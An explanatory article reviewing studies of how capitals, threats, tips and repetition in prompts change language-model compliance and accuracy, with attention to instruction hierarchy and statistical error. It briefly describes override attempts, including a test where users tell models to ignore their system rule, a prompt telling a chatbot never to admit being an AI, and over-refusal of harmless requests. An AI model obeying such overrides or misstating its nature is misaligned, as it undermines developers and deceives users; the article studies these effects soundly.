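# How emphasis, urgency and repetition in instructions change model compliance

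## What emphasis in a prompt is, and how its effect is measured

People steer a large language model with a prompt, which usually contains instructions such as "answer in French", "stay under 200 words" or "never discuss a competitor's prices". Models follow most instructions most of the time. When writers notice a lapse, they often put the rule in capitals, add MUST or CRITICAL, set a deadline, promise a reward, make a threat, or repeat the rule. Each of these is an emphasis cue, meaning a change to how an instruction reads that does not change what it asks for. Stakes framing is a statement that much depends on the answer, whether for the user, for other people or for the model itself.

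In March 2023, soon after OpenAI let developers write standing instructions for ChatGPT, the machine learning engineer Max Woolf built a chatbot that imitated GLaDOS, the hostile computer in the video game Portal. He gave it three rules in capitals: speak without emotion, never admit to being an AI language model, and never refuse a question. He told it to obey them "FOR ALL RESPONSES or you will DIE", and reported that it behaved flawlessly after that. A year later he tried to measure the effect by generating 100 stories for each of many promised tips and threats, and judged the result inconclusive.

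On 20 May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience in Miami that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them" and mentioned kidnapping as an example of a threat, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He gave no figures and did not explain what "better" meant.

### How an instruction reaches a model

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Changing "must" to "MUST" leaves the word the same for a human reader but can change which tokens the model receives, and even how many. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) had to allow for this even though it changed only the letter case of its test texts.

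To produce each new token, a model uses a mechanism called attention, which gives every earlier token a weight and draws on it in proportion to that weight. The model repeats this calculation across many parallel units (heads) and successive layers. Dillitzer and colleagues measure the attention on a phrase as its average weight across all heads and layers. Because the weights in each calculation add up to one, a capitalized phrase can gain attention only if another part of the prompt loses some. In their tests, more attention on the right passage sometimes came with a worse answer. They also found that capitals had less influence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer.

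Chat systems divide the prompt into messages and label each with its source. The system prompt holds the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user writes anything. The user message is what the person using the model types. If the model can call a tool, meaning a program such as a web search, the tool's output comes back as a message too. (OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and puts the developer's in a separate "developer" message. Elsewhere "system prompt" usually covers both.)

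An instruction conflict exists when no single reply can satisfy every instruction in the context. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it. The instruction hierarchy is the intended ranking for such cases, with system instructions first, followed by the developer's, the user's, and then any text that a tool returns.

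Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, write the ranking as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that the source at rank i would accept. Going down the ranks, the model narrows the set:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is left; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

A lower-ranked instruction counts only if it is compatible with everything above it. Emphasis plays no part in this procedure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, states that neither a shouted order to ignore previous instructions nor a warning that thousands of people will die should change how the model interprets a higher-ranked rule. If two messages of equal rank conflict, the model should follow the later one.

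Emphasis still has a legitimate but modest role. The Model Spec tells the model to consider the intent behind an instruction, and a developer's capitals are some evidence of what the developer cares about. But the Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as partly a target that current models do not fully meet. Only tests can show whether capitals and threats sway a model in practice.

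### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

If a model does "better" under a threat, the simplest reading is that its accuracy rose, meaning that it answered a larger share of questions correctly. Counting the correct answers to a set of physics problems with a threat attached measures accuracy, but not whether the model obeys rules. The measure for that is the compliance rate, the share of replies that follow an instruction in cases where it applies. A reply can satisfy either measure and fail the other. For example, a model told to answer in one sentence may give a correct answer that runs for a page.

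It is hard to measure which of two conflicting instructions a model prioritizes, because a failure can have more than one cause. If the system prompt demands valid JSON (a strict data format), the user asks for a poem, and the model returns broken JSON, it may have favored the user's request or may just be bad at JSON. Guo and colleagues deal with this by using rules so easy that a model that respects the ranking of instructions should nearly always pass. A high overall score can also hide differences between types of conflict. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, found that several models resisted unauthorized tool actions more reliably than they resisted planted instructions to change the language or the facts of a reply.

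Finally, a model can over-apply an instruction by following it in cases its writer did not mean it to cover. Over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, is closely related. Guo and colleagues worried that a model trained to guard secrets would learn to refuse whenever it saw a password, so they wrote test items in which the password is explicitly not confidential and counted refusals as failures. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini scored 0.79 out of 1 on these items before any training on them.

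Over-application is the easiest of these to miss, because a test can detect it only by including questions where the rule does not apply. Suppose a developer's system prompt contains the rule "Use the search tool for questions about current events." The developer compares it with a second version: "CRITICAL: You MUST use the search tool for questions about current events." Each version is tested on 100 questions where the rule applies, such as "Who won last night's election?", and 100 where it does not, such as "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" The numbers below are invented.

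| Wording | Searches where the rule applies (of 100) | Searches where it does not (of 100) | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 10 | 170 |
| Emphatic | 95 | 40 | 155 |

A developer who ran only the first hundred questions would see compliance rise from 80% to 95% and would ship the emphatic version. But on the second hundred, needless searches rise from 10% to 40%, so the emphatic wording makes the model decide correctly less often overall. The model searches more readily on both kinds of question and is no better at telling them apart, since the gap between the two search rates shrinks from 70 percentage points to 55.

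The emphatic wording might still be better overall. It produces 15 extra useful searches and 30 extra useless ones, so it does more good than harm if a missed search is more than twice as harmful as a needless one. A missed search that leads to an outdated election result probably is. But this assumes that half of all questions concern current events. If only one in five does, a missed search has to be more than eight times as harmful to justify the capitals. Compliance rates don't measure how harmful each error is or how many questions concern current events.

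### Sampling error

Real counts also vary more than these, because a model chooses its tokens partly at random. The same prompt can lead to a search on one run and not on the next. Two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models, according to the paper on *evalci* (2026), a software library for analyzing such tests.

For an outcome that is either yes or no, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual measure of this uncertainty:

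standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the observed share and n is the number of independent trials. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. If a model follows a rule 80% of the time, ten trials give a standard error of 12.6 points and an interval of about 25 points on either side. The upper end of that interval is above 100%, which shows that the formula is crude for so few trials. With 4,950 trials, the standard error is 0.6 points and the interval is about 1.1 points on either side.

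The ten or so trials a developer might run in an afternoon aren't enough. A model that follows a rule 80% of the time will score ten out of ten in about one of every nine sets of ten trials, and a developer who has just added a threat to the prompt will be tempted to credit it for the perfect score. Comparing two wordings is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. In the search example, the 15-point gain in compliance has a standard error of about 4.6 points with 100 questions per wording. With ten, it would be about 14 points, nearly as large as the gain.

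In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each model 198 science questions 25 times under each wording, for a total of 4,950 answers per model and wording. These are not independent trials, because a question that is hard for a model on the first attempt will probably be hard on the other 24.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. The second model would lead by two however many times the test was repeated, but with a fresh set of 100 questions, each score would typically move by about five. Repeating a test reduces the noise from varying answers but not the noise from the choice of questions.

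If questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always gets right, Miller's formulas give a standard error of 3.6 points for 198 questions answered once each. Answering each question 25 times lowers it to 2.1, and any number of further repeats would lower it only slightly more. Treating all 4,950 answers as independent would give 0.7, a third of the correct value.

This correction matters for claims about questions in general, but much less for the narrower claim that a threat changed the scores on these particular 198 questions, where only the variation in answers counts. In a test of emphasis, the experimenter can also ask the same questions with both wordings and compare the results question by question. A hard question is usually hard with both, so much of the noise cancels. According to Wang's figures for comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming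 problems, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to be convincing. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers reduces that to between 2 and 4 points.

Miller advises against setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero just to reduce noise. At zero, a model that had a 49% chance of starting a search with its next token never does so, and one that had a 51% chance always does. Capitalizing a word could therefore raise the chance by only two percentage points but appear to change the model from never searching to always searching.

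### What else changes along with the emphasis

Even a large, carefully measured difference in compliance between an emphatic prompt and a plain one may have little to do with emphasis. Threats and pleas make a prompt longer, and the added length alone may change how the model responds. A fair test would add a neutral sentence of about the same length to the plain version, in the same place.

Added information is harder to spot. Woolf's threat also told the model that the rules held "FOR ALL RESPONSES", which clarified their scope, but a more polite sentence could have done that just as well. Extra information can also make results worse. Meincke and colleagues tried one threat written as an email about shutting the model down, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with it because the model engaged with the email instead of answering the question.

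Repeating a rule at the end of a prompt also puts it closer to the point where the model starts writing. If the second copy is in a later message, it may also gain authority, since under OpenAI's rules a later message overrides an earlier one of the same rank. An improvement could come from the repetition, the new position, or both, and only a test that moves the rule without repeating it can separate the two effects.

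Capitalizing text comes closest to adding emphasis without changing anything else. Dillitzer and colleagues required each altered text to match the original letter for letter once converted back to lower case. This keeps the wording, order and information constant, though the tokens can still change.

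## Capital letters: a 2026 study of attention and accuracy in thirteen models

To isolate the effect of capital letters, Dillitzer and colleagues changed only the letter case of ordinary test questions. They recorded how much attention the altered words received and whether the model answered correctly. They tested 13 open models, all small by current standards. The largest has about 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Four of the models accept images as well as text. Of the nine text-only models, seven answer directly and two, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, are reasoning models.

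The text models answered questions from three standard sets. MMLU-Pro has hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, most with ten options. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, usually with four options. In SQuADv2, the model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question about it. The study scores these answers with F1, which measures how much the words of the reply overlap with those of the reference answer, so a long reply scores poorly even if it contains the right answer.

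The scores change in fixed steps, which imply about 1,200 questions from MMLU-Pro but fewer than 120 from each of the other two sets. One ARC-Challenge question changes the score by 0.85 percentage points.

### Which words the researchers capitalized

Dillitzer and colleagues treated the correct answer to each question as the target. In a multiple-choice question, the target is the correct option, and in SQuADv2 it is the phrase in the passage that answers the question. They then applied 15 combinations of case to the target and the rest of the text. Some put the target in capitals, title case (Like This) or alternating case (lIkE tHiS). Others changed the whole text uniformly or put everything except the target in capitals.

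The table gives results for four of these combinations on two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The examples are invented and use "carbon dioxide" as the correct answer. Each number is the average change, in percentage points, from the normally written text across the three sets of questions.

| Change | Example | Qwen: attention on answer | Qwen: score | Llama: attention on answer | Llama: score |
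|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in capitals | plants absorb CARBON DIOXIDE | +2.0 | +1.9 | +0.6 | +8.9 |
| Everything in capitals | PLANTS ABSORB CARBON DIOXIDE | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Answer in alternating case | plants absorb cArBoN dIoXiDe | +2.8 | −2.6 | +1.1 | −14.0 |
| Everything but the answer in capitals | PLANTS ABSORB carbon dioxide | +0.3 | −1.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

### How they measured attention

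The researchers took their measurements after the model had read the prompt but before it wrote anything. Although the main text of the paper describes an average over all layers and heads, the detailed protocol in the appendix uses only the final layer, averaged over its heads. It discards the weights on the system prompt and on special control tokens, then rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one. The attention on the answer is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

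attention on A = Σⱼ∈A āⱼ / Σⱼ∈T āⱼ

Here T is the set of tokens in the question text, A is the set of tokens in the answer, and āⱼ is the average weight that token j receives. When the text is in normal case, Qwen2.5-7B's figure for MMLU-Pro is 0.037, so the correct answer receives 3.7% of the attention on the text.

A sum like this could rise just because capitals break a word into more tokens. Llama-3 models read "running" as one token, "RUNNING" as two and "RuNnInG" as five. To check, Dillitzer and colleagues selected sentences in which changing the case didn't change the number of tokens. Capitals still raised attention on the target word by 0.54 points, and alternating case raised it by 2.35, so extra tokens don't account for the whole effect. (The paper describes the tokens themselves as unchanged too, but identical tokens would produce identical attention, so only their number can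 have stayed the same.)

### More attention, but not always better answers

On Qwen2.5-7B, the model the researchers examined most closely, capitalizing the answer and putting the rest in lower case raised the average score by 1.85 points. That average gives equal weight to three different results: 31 more correct answers on MMLU-Pro, one more on ARC-Challenge, and a gain of about two points in F1 on SQuADv2. The tables give no margins of error, which matter for a gain this small.

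The results are clearer for the seven direct-answer models, which all did better on both multiple-choice sets when the correct option was in capitals. The largest average gain was 8.95 points, for Llama-3.1-8B with the rest of the text in its original case. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 29.6% to 44.2%, far more than chance variation would produce with 1,200 questions.

Alternating case attracted more attention than capitals in six of the seven models (all but Mistral-7B), but when the rest of the text was in lower case, it reduced the average score of all seven. Llama-3.1-8B again had the largest drop, 13.96 points, mostly because its correct answers on ARC-Challenge fell from 85 to 49 out of 117.

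Dillitzer and colleagues argue that alternating case causes problems because it draws so much attention that too little is left for the surrounding text. In one attention head of Qwen2.5-7B, attention on the target rose by 18.9 points. But alternating case also splits a familiar word into fragments that the model has rarely seen together, and that alone could make an option hard to understand. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because each change of case alters both the attention on a word and the tokens that represent it.

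Comparing models also weakens the idea that attention drives accuracy. With the answer in capitals, Llama's attention to it rose less than a third as much as Qwen's, but Llama's score rose almost five times as much. HumanEval, a programming test, gives another reason for doubt. Qwen2.5-7B solved 11.9% of the problems as normally written and 17.0% with the target words in capitals. It also solved 17.0% with everything in lower case, which hardly changed its attention.

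An earlier study of emphasis had found the same mismatch between attention and accuracy. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, tested nine older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, on questions about a passage. They put asterisks, quotation marks or tags, but not capitals, around the question, the passage or both, and in some tests they adjusted the attention weights directly. In their main comparison of four models, accuracy averaged 43.17% without emphasis and 47.31% with it. When they replaced asterisks around the question with quotation marks, GPT-2 Large's accuracy on one dataset rose from 22.1% to 29.7%, but the measured attention on the question stayed the same.

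The direct adjustments come closer to testing attention itself because they don't change the text. Shaier and colleagues took selected attention heads and multiplied the attention weights on everything outside the chosen passage or question by 0.001. Average accuracy with this method was 49.39%, so forcing attention onto the right part of a prompt can help. But they had chosen the heads by how much each improved performance, and the method still lowered GPT-J's accuracy from 46.2% to 41.7% on a set of deliberately hard questions.

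The effects of visible marks varied even more. Tags around the passage raised GPT-J's accuracy on one dataset from 33.3% to 69.0%, while asterisks in the same place lowered it to 26.9%. The scoring may explain part of these differences. Shaier and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if it contained the reference answer word for word, so emphasizing a passage could raise the score just by making a model more likely to copy the passage's exact wording. When they checked 100 of Llama 2's replies by hand, they accepted 82%, compared with 58% under automatic scoring.

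In these prompts, the question most resembles an instruction, because it specifies what the model should do with the passage. Emphasizing the question alone gave an average accuracy of 43.68%, only half a percentage point above no emphasis, compared with 49.21% for emphasizing the passage alone.

### The capitals were on the correct answer

Dillitzer and colleagues capitalized only the correct answer in multiple-choice questions with ten options, so a model could choose correctly by picking the capitalized option, without knowing the subject. By contrast, Shaier and colleagues emphasized whole passages, which didn't reveal where the answer was.

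The models didn't exploit the pattern to that extent, since Llama-3.1-8B still missed more than half of the MMLU-Pro questions. But even without detecting the pattern, a model with a slight bias toward capitalized options would score higher if the capitalized option is always correct. The researchers chose this design to control exactly where the emphasis fell, and they present it as a study of how models behave, not as a way to improve accuracy. Nobody could use it that way, because they would have to know the right answer to capitalize it.

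Another of their experiments suggests that such a bias exists. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generate 500 neutral sentences, each with one target word, and asked Qwen2.5-7B which single word had received its "primary focus". The model named the target 12.6% of the time when the sentence was in normal case and 93.0% of the time when the target was in capitals and the rest in lower case. Dillitzer and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's reports reflect its measured attention. It also means that capitals can make a model answer with a word it would otherwise have no reason to choose. The effect is probably weaker in a science question, because asking about focus prompts the model to name whatever stands out.

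The results for the three question sets fit this explanation fairly well. Capitalizing the answer raised the average score of the seven direct-answer models by 8.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 6.7 on ARC-Challenge, but by only 1.1 on SQuADv2. A bias toward capitals should matter most where the model picks from a short list. In SQuADv2 the model has to write the answer itself, and Qwen2.5-7B did almost as well there with the entire text in capitals (an F1 of 64.5) as with only the answer in capitals (64.8). The fit isn't perfect, since a capitalized phrase in a lower-case passage is also a strong hint. The F1 score may hide some of the benefit, because several models seem to have lost most of their points for wordy replies.

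In the reversed condition, with the answer in lower case and everything else in capitals, average scores across the seven models fell by 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 4.6 on ARC-Challenge, and barely moved on SQuADv2. A lower-case option among capitalized ones looks just as different from its surroundings as a capitalized option among lower-case ones, so neither unusual case nor contrast is enough to raise accuracy. Something about capitals in particular makes the model more likely to choose the words written in them.

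But the reversed condition doesn't rule out a simple bias toward capitalized options. Such a bias would make the model choose the correct answer more often when only that answer is in capitals and less often when only the other options are, and both happened. The condition is also a poor test of the effect of reducing attention to the answer, because on Qwen2.5-7B that attention rose slightly while the score fell.

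A better test would capitalize one wrong option. If the model then chose that option much more often, capitals would be drawing it to an answer whether or not it was right. If its choices hardly changed, capitals would seem to help the model consider an option without biasing it toward that option. None of the 15 combinations capitalizes just one wrong option, so we don't know how much of the 8.95-point gain came from marking the answer.

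### Reasoning models and images

Dillitzer and colleagues report that attention and accuracy in the two text-only reasoning models mostly moved by less than half a point. They suggest that the thinking phase filters out typography. The accuracy figures can't support this, because both models got nearly everything wrong and their scores had little room to fall. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 3.7% on MMLU-Pro and 6.8% on ARC-Challenge. gpt-oss-20B scored 0.3% (four correct answers out of 1,203) and 0.9%. Random guessing would score around 10% and 25%. Results this far below chance suggest that the test failed to capture the models' answers, perhaps by cutting them off before they finished thinking.

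The attention figures don't support the explanation either. The researchers measured attention before the model had written its first token, so no thinking had taken place. The changes also look small partly because the reasoning models gave the answer so little attention without capitals. On ARC-Challenge, capitals raised the answer's share of attention from 0.6% to 0.9% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 6.1% to 8.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, which are proportionally similar increases. Reasoning models may well be less sensitive to capitals, but this study is weak evidence for it.

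The researchers also tested the four models that accept images, changing the case of a written description but not the picture. Averaged over all the case changes, the picture's share of attention fell by 1.85 points, while the described object's share of the attention on the picture rose by 1.55 points. The picture's share fell more in the reasoning models than in the others. These tests measured only attention, so they don't show whether the models understood the pictures better or worse.

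### Capitals in an actual request

All these accuracy tests capitalized material that a model had to read or choose from, not a rule such as "NEVER mention prices". If the gains came from a bias toward choosing capitalized options, they might not carry over to rules, because a model has to apply a rule while writing something else rather than choose it from a list.

*Does SHOUTING at LLMs help?* is a short account of a 2025 test of obedience. The system prompt gave a rule, such as to respond only with the number 42, and the user told the model to ignore it and give today's date. The author then typed the user's request in capitals to see whether more models would break the rule. The reported effect was 2% to 3%, and only among the "good models", those that had mostly followed the system prompt before.

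The full results, in *System Prompt Overrides*, cover 36 models with ten cases each. One case therefore changes a single model's score by ten percentage points, several times the claimed effect. Across all 360 cases, the models followed the system rule slightly more often when the user shouted (225 times) than when the user wrote normally (220 times), but the difference is well within chance.

Luck in the first run is a likelier explanation than capitals for the drop among the good models. Twelve models passed at least nine of their ten cases in that run, for a total of 114 out of 120. They passed 104 when the user shouted, but they also dropped to 108 when the author reran the test without capitals, at a temperature of 0.7. Models picked for a high score have usually been a little lucky, and they tend to score lower the next time whatever changes. The other 24 models improved, from 106 passes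 in the first run to 115 in the rerun and 121 with shouting. The author names three models that began to ignore the system prompt when shouted at: o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 3 Beta. Each of them also failed one case in the rerun without capitals.

The author acknowledges that ten cases per model are too few and that the effect is weak. The design also has a limitation that more cases would not fix. The capitals were in the user's request to break a rule, so the study could test whether shouting helps a user override a developer, but not whether a developer's rule works better in capitals. Because the whole request was in capitals, no part of it stood out.

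No test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have capitalized a single rule, left the rest of the prompt alone and counted how often models followed it. The closest is *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), which made many kinds of small changes to test questions, including changes of case. One of its test sets was IFEval, whose prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Changing the case of some of the text in about 100 of these prompts switched 5% to 14% of the results between pass and fail, depending on the model. That figure counts improvements and failures together, so it shows that case can matter but not that capitals help. The changes also included lower case and alternating case as well as capitals, and they were made to words anywhere in the prompt, not specifically to the rule.

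Inferal's *Why AI Agents Ignore Your Instructions* tested real rules on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet but changed several things at once. One rule told the model to use the company's own version of a common programming command. When Inferal moved its most important rules to the top of the file and gave them strong formatting, compliance with this rule rose from 20% (two of ten runs) to 44% (four of nine). Inferal's advice describes strong formatting as bold type, capitals and words such as NEVER. The samples were small, and the new position could account for the whole gain. When the file was cut to three rules, the model used the correct commit format (the layout for describing a code change) in every run, compared with fewer than half of the runs with the emphatic version.

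Larger experiments on the layout of instructions have not tested capitals. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) collected 4,800 replies from five models and compared rules written as markdown (text with simple formatting marks), plain text, prose and tables. Once a prompt contained 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any format. A study of that size could settle the question about capitals by adding a version of each prompt with one rule capitalized.

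## Threats and tips: the Wharton benchmark tests

Researchers have tested threats and promises of reward more thoroughly than capital letters, but mostly on questions with one right answer, so they have measured accuracy much more than compliance.

### EmotionPrompt and the first tests of tips

Much of the early belief in such lines comes from EmotionPrompt, a method that Li, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023). It adds one of 11 sentences, such as "This is very important to my career," to the end of a prompt. They tested it on six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, with 24 fairly simple tasks from the Instruction Induction collection and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8% on the first set and 115% on the second.

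Both figures depend on picking the best of the 11 sentences after seeing the scores. On the simple tasks, the six models averaged 51.65% with the original prompts. With an added sentence, they averaged 51.98% across all 11 sentences and 55.24% with the best ones. GPT-4's score fell slightly with the average sentence, from 80.75% to 78.96%. Li and colleagues also ran these tasks with worked examples in the prompt, with machine-written prompts, and with both. Their 8% is the average gain from the best sentences over all four setups, compared with 2.2% for the average sentence.

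The 115% figure is even less reliable. It is the average of a 17% gain with human-written prompts and a 213% gain with machine-written ones. The 213% gain was a rise from 2.39 to 7.47 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is expert performance, so the models were still much closer to random guessing than to expert performance.

Some of the sentences also changed the task. One asked the model for a confidence score and another asked for its main reasons, so neither tests emphasis alone. In a separate test, 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, and their ratings were 10.9% higher on average when the prompt included an added sentence. But GPT-4 wrote only one answer to each question with each type of prompt, so some of the difference could be luck.

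In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested the effect of offering tips to GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, an idea that came from a social media post. They used 11,000 questions, most of which asked for a label, such as whether a tweet was sarcastic, and ended some prompts with a line like "I'm going to tip $10 for a perfect response!" The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

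| Line at the end of the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 |
| "I won't tip by the way." | 78.0 | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 |
| $1 tip | 78.2 | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 |
| $10 tip | 78.3 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 |
| $100 tip | 78.2 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| $1,000 tip | 78.1 | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed. The smallest Llama model gained about ten points from a small tip, but it also gained 7.6 points from just rephrasing the question as a command. The largest did worse with every tip and lost 8.1 points at $1,000. In all three Llama models, accuracy fell as the tip rose from $10 to $1,000, although a larger incentive should have raised it.

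Woolf's 2024 analysis came closer to testing obedience. He asked GPT-3.5 for stories of exactly 200 characters and measured how far each one missed. A $500 tip and a $100,000 bonus brought the lengths closer to the target, but a $1,000 tip made the average length worse. A death threat in capitals did better than the same threat in normal case. For most incentives, though, a statistical test found no significant difference from the lengths he got with no incentive. He didn't rely on the few exceptions because so many other incentives had failed the same test.

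### Eight variations on five models

Meincke and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School published a much larger test in August 2025. They compared a plain baseline with eight variations on five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model o4-mini. They used the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65%, and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered each question 25 times under each wording, for a total of about 335,000 answers.

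Two variations offered a tip, one of a thousand dollars and the other of a trillion. Three were short threats: to punch the model, to report it to HR, and "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" One used the EmotionPrompt line about the user's career. The other two were longer. One was an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. The other cast the model as an expert who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment, whose predecessor had died for not checking their work, and who would earn a billion dollars for doing the job well.

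The eight prompt variations made little difference overall. Testing them on five models gave 40 comparisons with the baseline for each set of questions. Meincke and colleagues found 5 statistically significant differences on GPQA Diamond and 10 on MMLU-Pro, and most of the effects were small.

One of the five was the career line on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the August report lists as "Baseline vs. Important to Career" with a difference of −0.040. An earlier report by the same team, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), always subtracts the second condition from the first. If the August report does the same, the career line scored four points higher than the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.5 points. That interval is too wide for the team to have treated all 4,950 answers as independent, so it appears to have allowed for differences between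 questions.

The shutdown email did the clearest harm. It distracted Gemini 1.5 Flash from the science questions and sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy scores alone don't show whether a model was distracted or lacked the knowledge to answer.

The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly ten points, the largest gain. With 2,500 answers per wording, random variation in the model's answers can't explain a gain that large. But the prompt combined a reward, a threat, a claim of expertise and an instruction to complete the task fully, and any of these could be responsible. Meincke and colleagues call the gain a quirk of one model and don't recommend the prompt as a strategy.

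### How many of the differences are chance?

At the usual 5% significance level, a wording with no effect has one chance in 20 of appearing to have one. Forty such comparisons would produce about two false positives:

40 × 0.05 = 2

The Wharton team found more than that on both sets of questions. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce five or more significant results about 5% of the time and ten or more about once in 50,000. But they aren't independent, because all eight variations on a model share the same baseline. If the baseline run scored low by chance, several variations would look good at once.

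The two Gemini models account for 14 of the 15 significant differences. The three OpenAI models account for 48 of the 80 comparisons but only one significant difference (for o4-mini), fewer than the roughly 2.4 expected by chance. So there is no sign that threats or rewards affected the OpenAI models' average accuracy. They probably did affect the Gemini models, though some of those effects were harmful.

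A stricter test divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.00125 for 40 comparisons. The career line's p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the line had no effect) was 0.002, so the result would narrowly fail. This correction is conservative and the effect may well be real, but it would be a gain of a few points on one model that Google has since replaced.

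### Why the swings on single questions are no use

Accuracy changed much more on individual questions than on average. A prompt variation raised accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on some questions and lowered it by as much as 35 on others. These changes don't necessarily mean that threats work when used on the right questions.

Some of these swings are probably luck. For one model, a gain of 36 points on a question means nine more correct answers out of 25. If a model has an even chance of answering correctly under both wordings, it will give at least nine more correct answers under the second about once in 130 comparisons. The GPQA Diamond test made 1,584 comparisons for each model (198 questions times eight variations). Scores vary this much only on questions near even odds, but it wouldn't take many of those to produce a few large gains.

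Other differences are too large for that explanation. In their first report, Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o each science question 100 times with a prompt that began either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question." One version scored 61 points higher on one question, and the other scored 63 points higher on another. Averaged over all 198 questions, they did about equally well. The temperature was zero, which may have exaggerated the differences.

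If a threat really does change accuracy on a particular question, a developer can benefit only by knowing in advance whether it helps or hurts. Finding out takes many trials and the correct answer, and a developer who already has the correct answer doesn't need to ask the model. With new questions, the developer can only add the threat to all of them, and the gains and losses then roughly cancel.

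Choosing the best-scoring wording after a test overstates how much it helps. Suppose nine wordings all give a model a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. If a developer tries each one 25 times, the best of the nine will typically score about 65%. This looks like a 15-point gain, but the winning wording will tend to score about 50% in the next test. The best-of-11 scores for EmotionPrompt have the same problem.

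The swings would be useful if they followed a pattern that carried over to new questions. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict them, but *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to learn such a pattern for sentences that express a user's emotions. The researchers tested training questions with each of six emotions, recorded which ones led to correct answers, and trained a small network to pick an emotion for each new question. On five sets of questions, its picks did at least as well as the average fixed emotion, and often better. This is some evidence of a usable pattern, but the gains were modest, and a network can beat the average just by learning to avoid the emotions that usually lower accuracy.

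Accuracy changed little when Zhao and colleagues used the same emotion for every question. On grade-school math problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.97% with no emotional sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one at the start. Paraphrasing the prompt lowered its scores more, to between 88.36% and 93.47%. Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely afraid" instead of "I am afraid", made only a small further difference on medical questions. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) also reports that emotional additions changed accuracy by about 2% or less on average.

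### A study that found gains of over 1,000%

A month before the Wharton report, *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) reported improvements of up to 1,336% under threat. The study collected 3,390 replies from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on ten kinds of task, including policy analysis, medical ethics and programming. It compared a neutral prompt with five others, which mentioned serious consequences, harm to people, demands from senior leadership, the model's reputation as an expert, or an urgent deadline.

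None of the paper's 11 measures counts correct answers. Three are the number of characters, words and sentences. Others count formal expressions or words that express certainty, or measure the variety of vocabulary. The measure closest to quality scores how similar a reply is to reference texts from the same field, and its largest gain was 84%. The 1,336% figure is an increase in formal language, and the largest increase in the paper's table for response length is 973%.

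Percentages like these are easy to reach from a low starting point. If a plain reply has one formal expression per thousand words and a threatened reply has 14, the increase is 1,300%. One of the paper's examples asks for a Python function that sorts a list of integers. The plain answer calls Python's built-in sorting function and takes 89 characters, and GPT-4, Claude or Gemini could hardly do better. After a prompt about critical systems and serious consequences, the reply runs to 1,247 characters. It sorts the list the same way, using the same built-in function, but adds documentation and error checks that some programmers would want in critical software.

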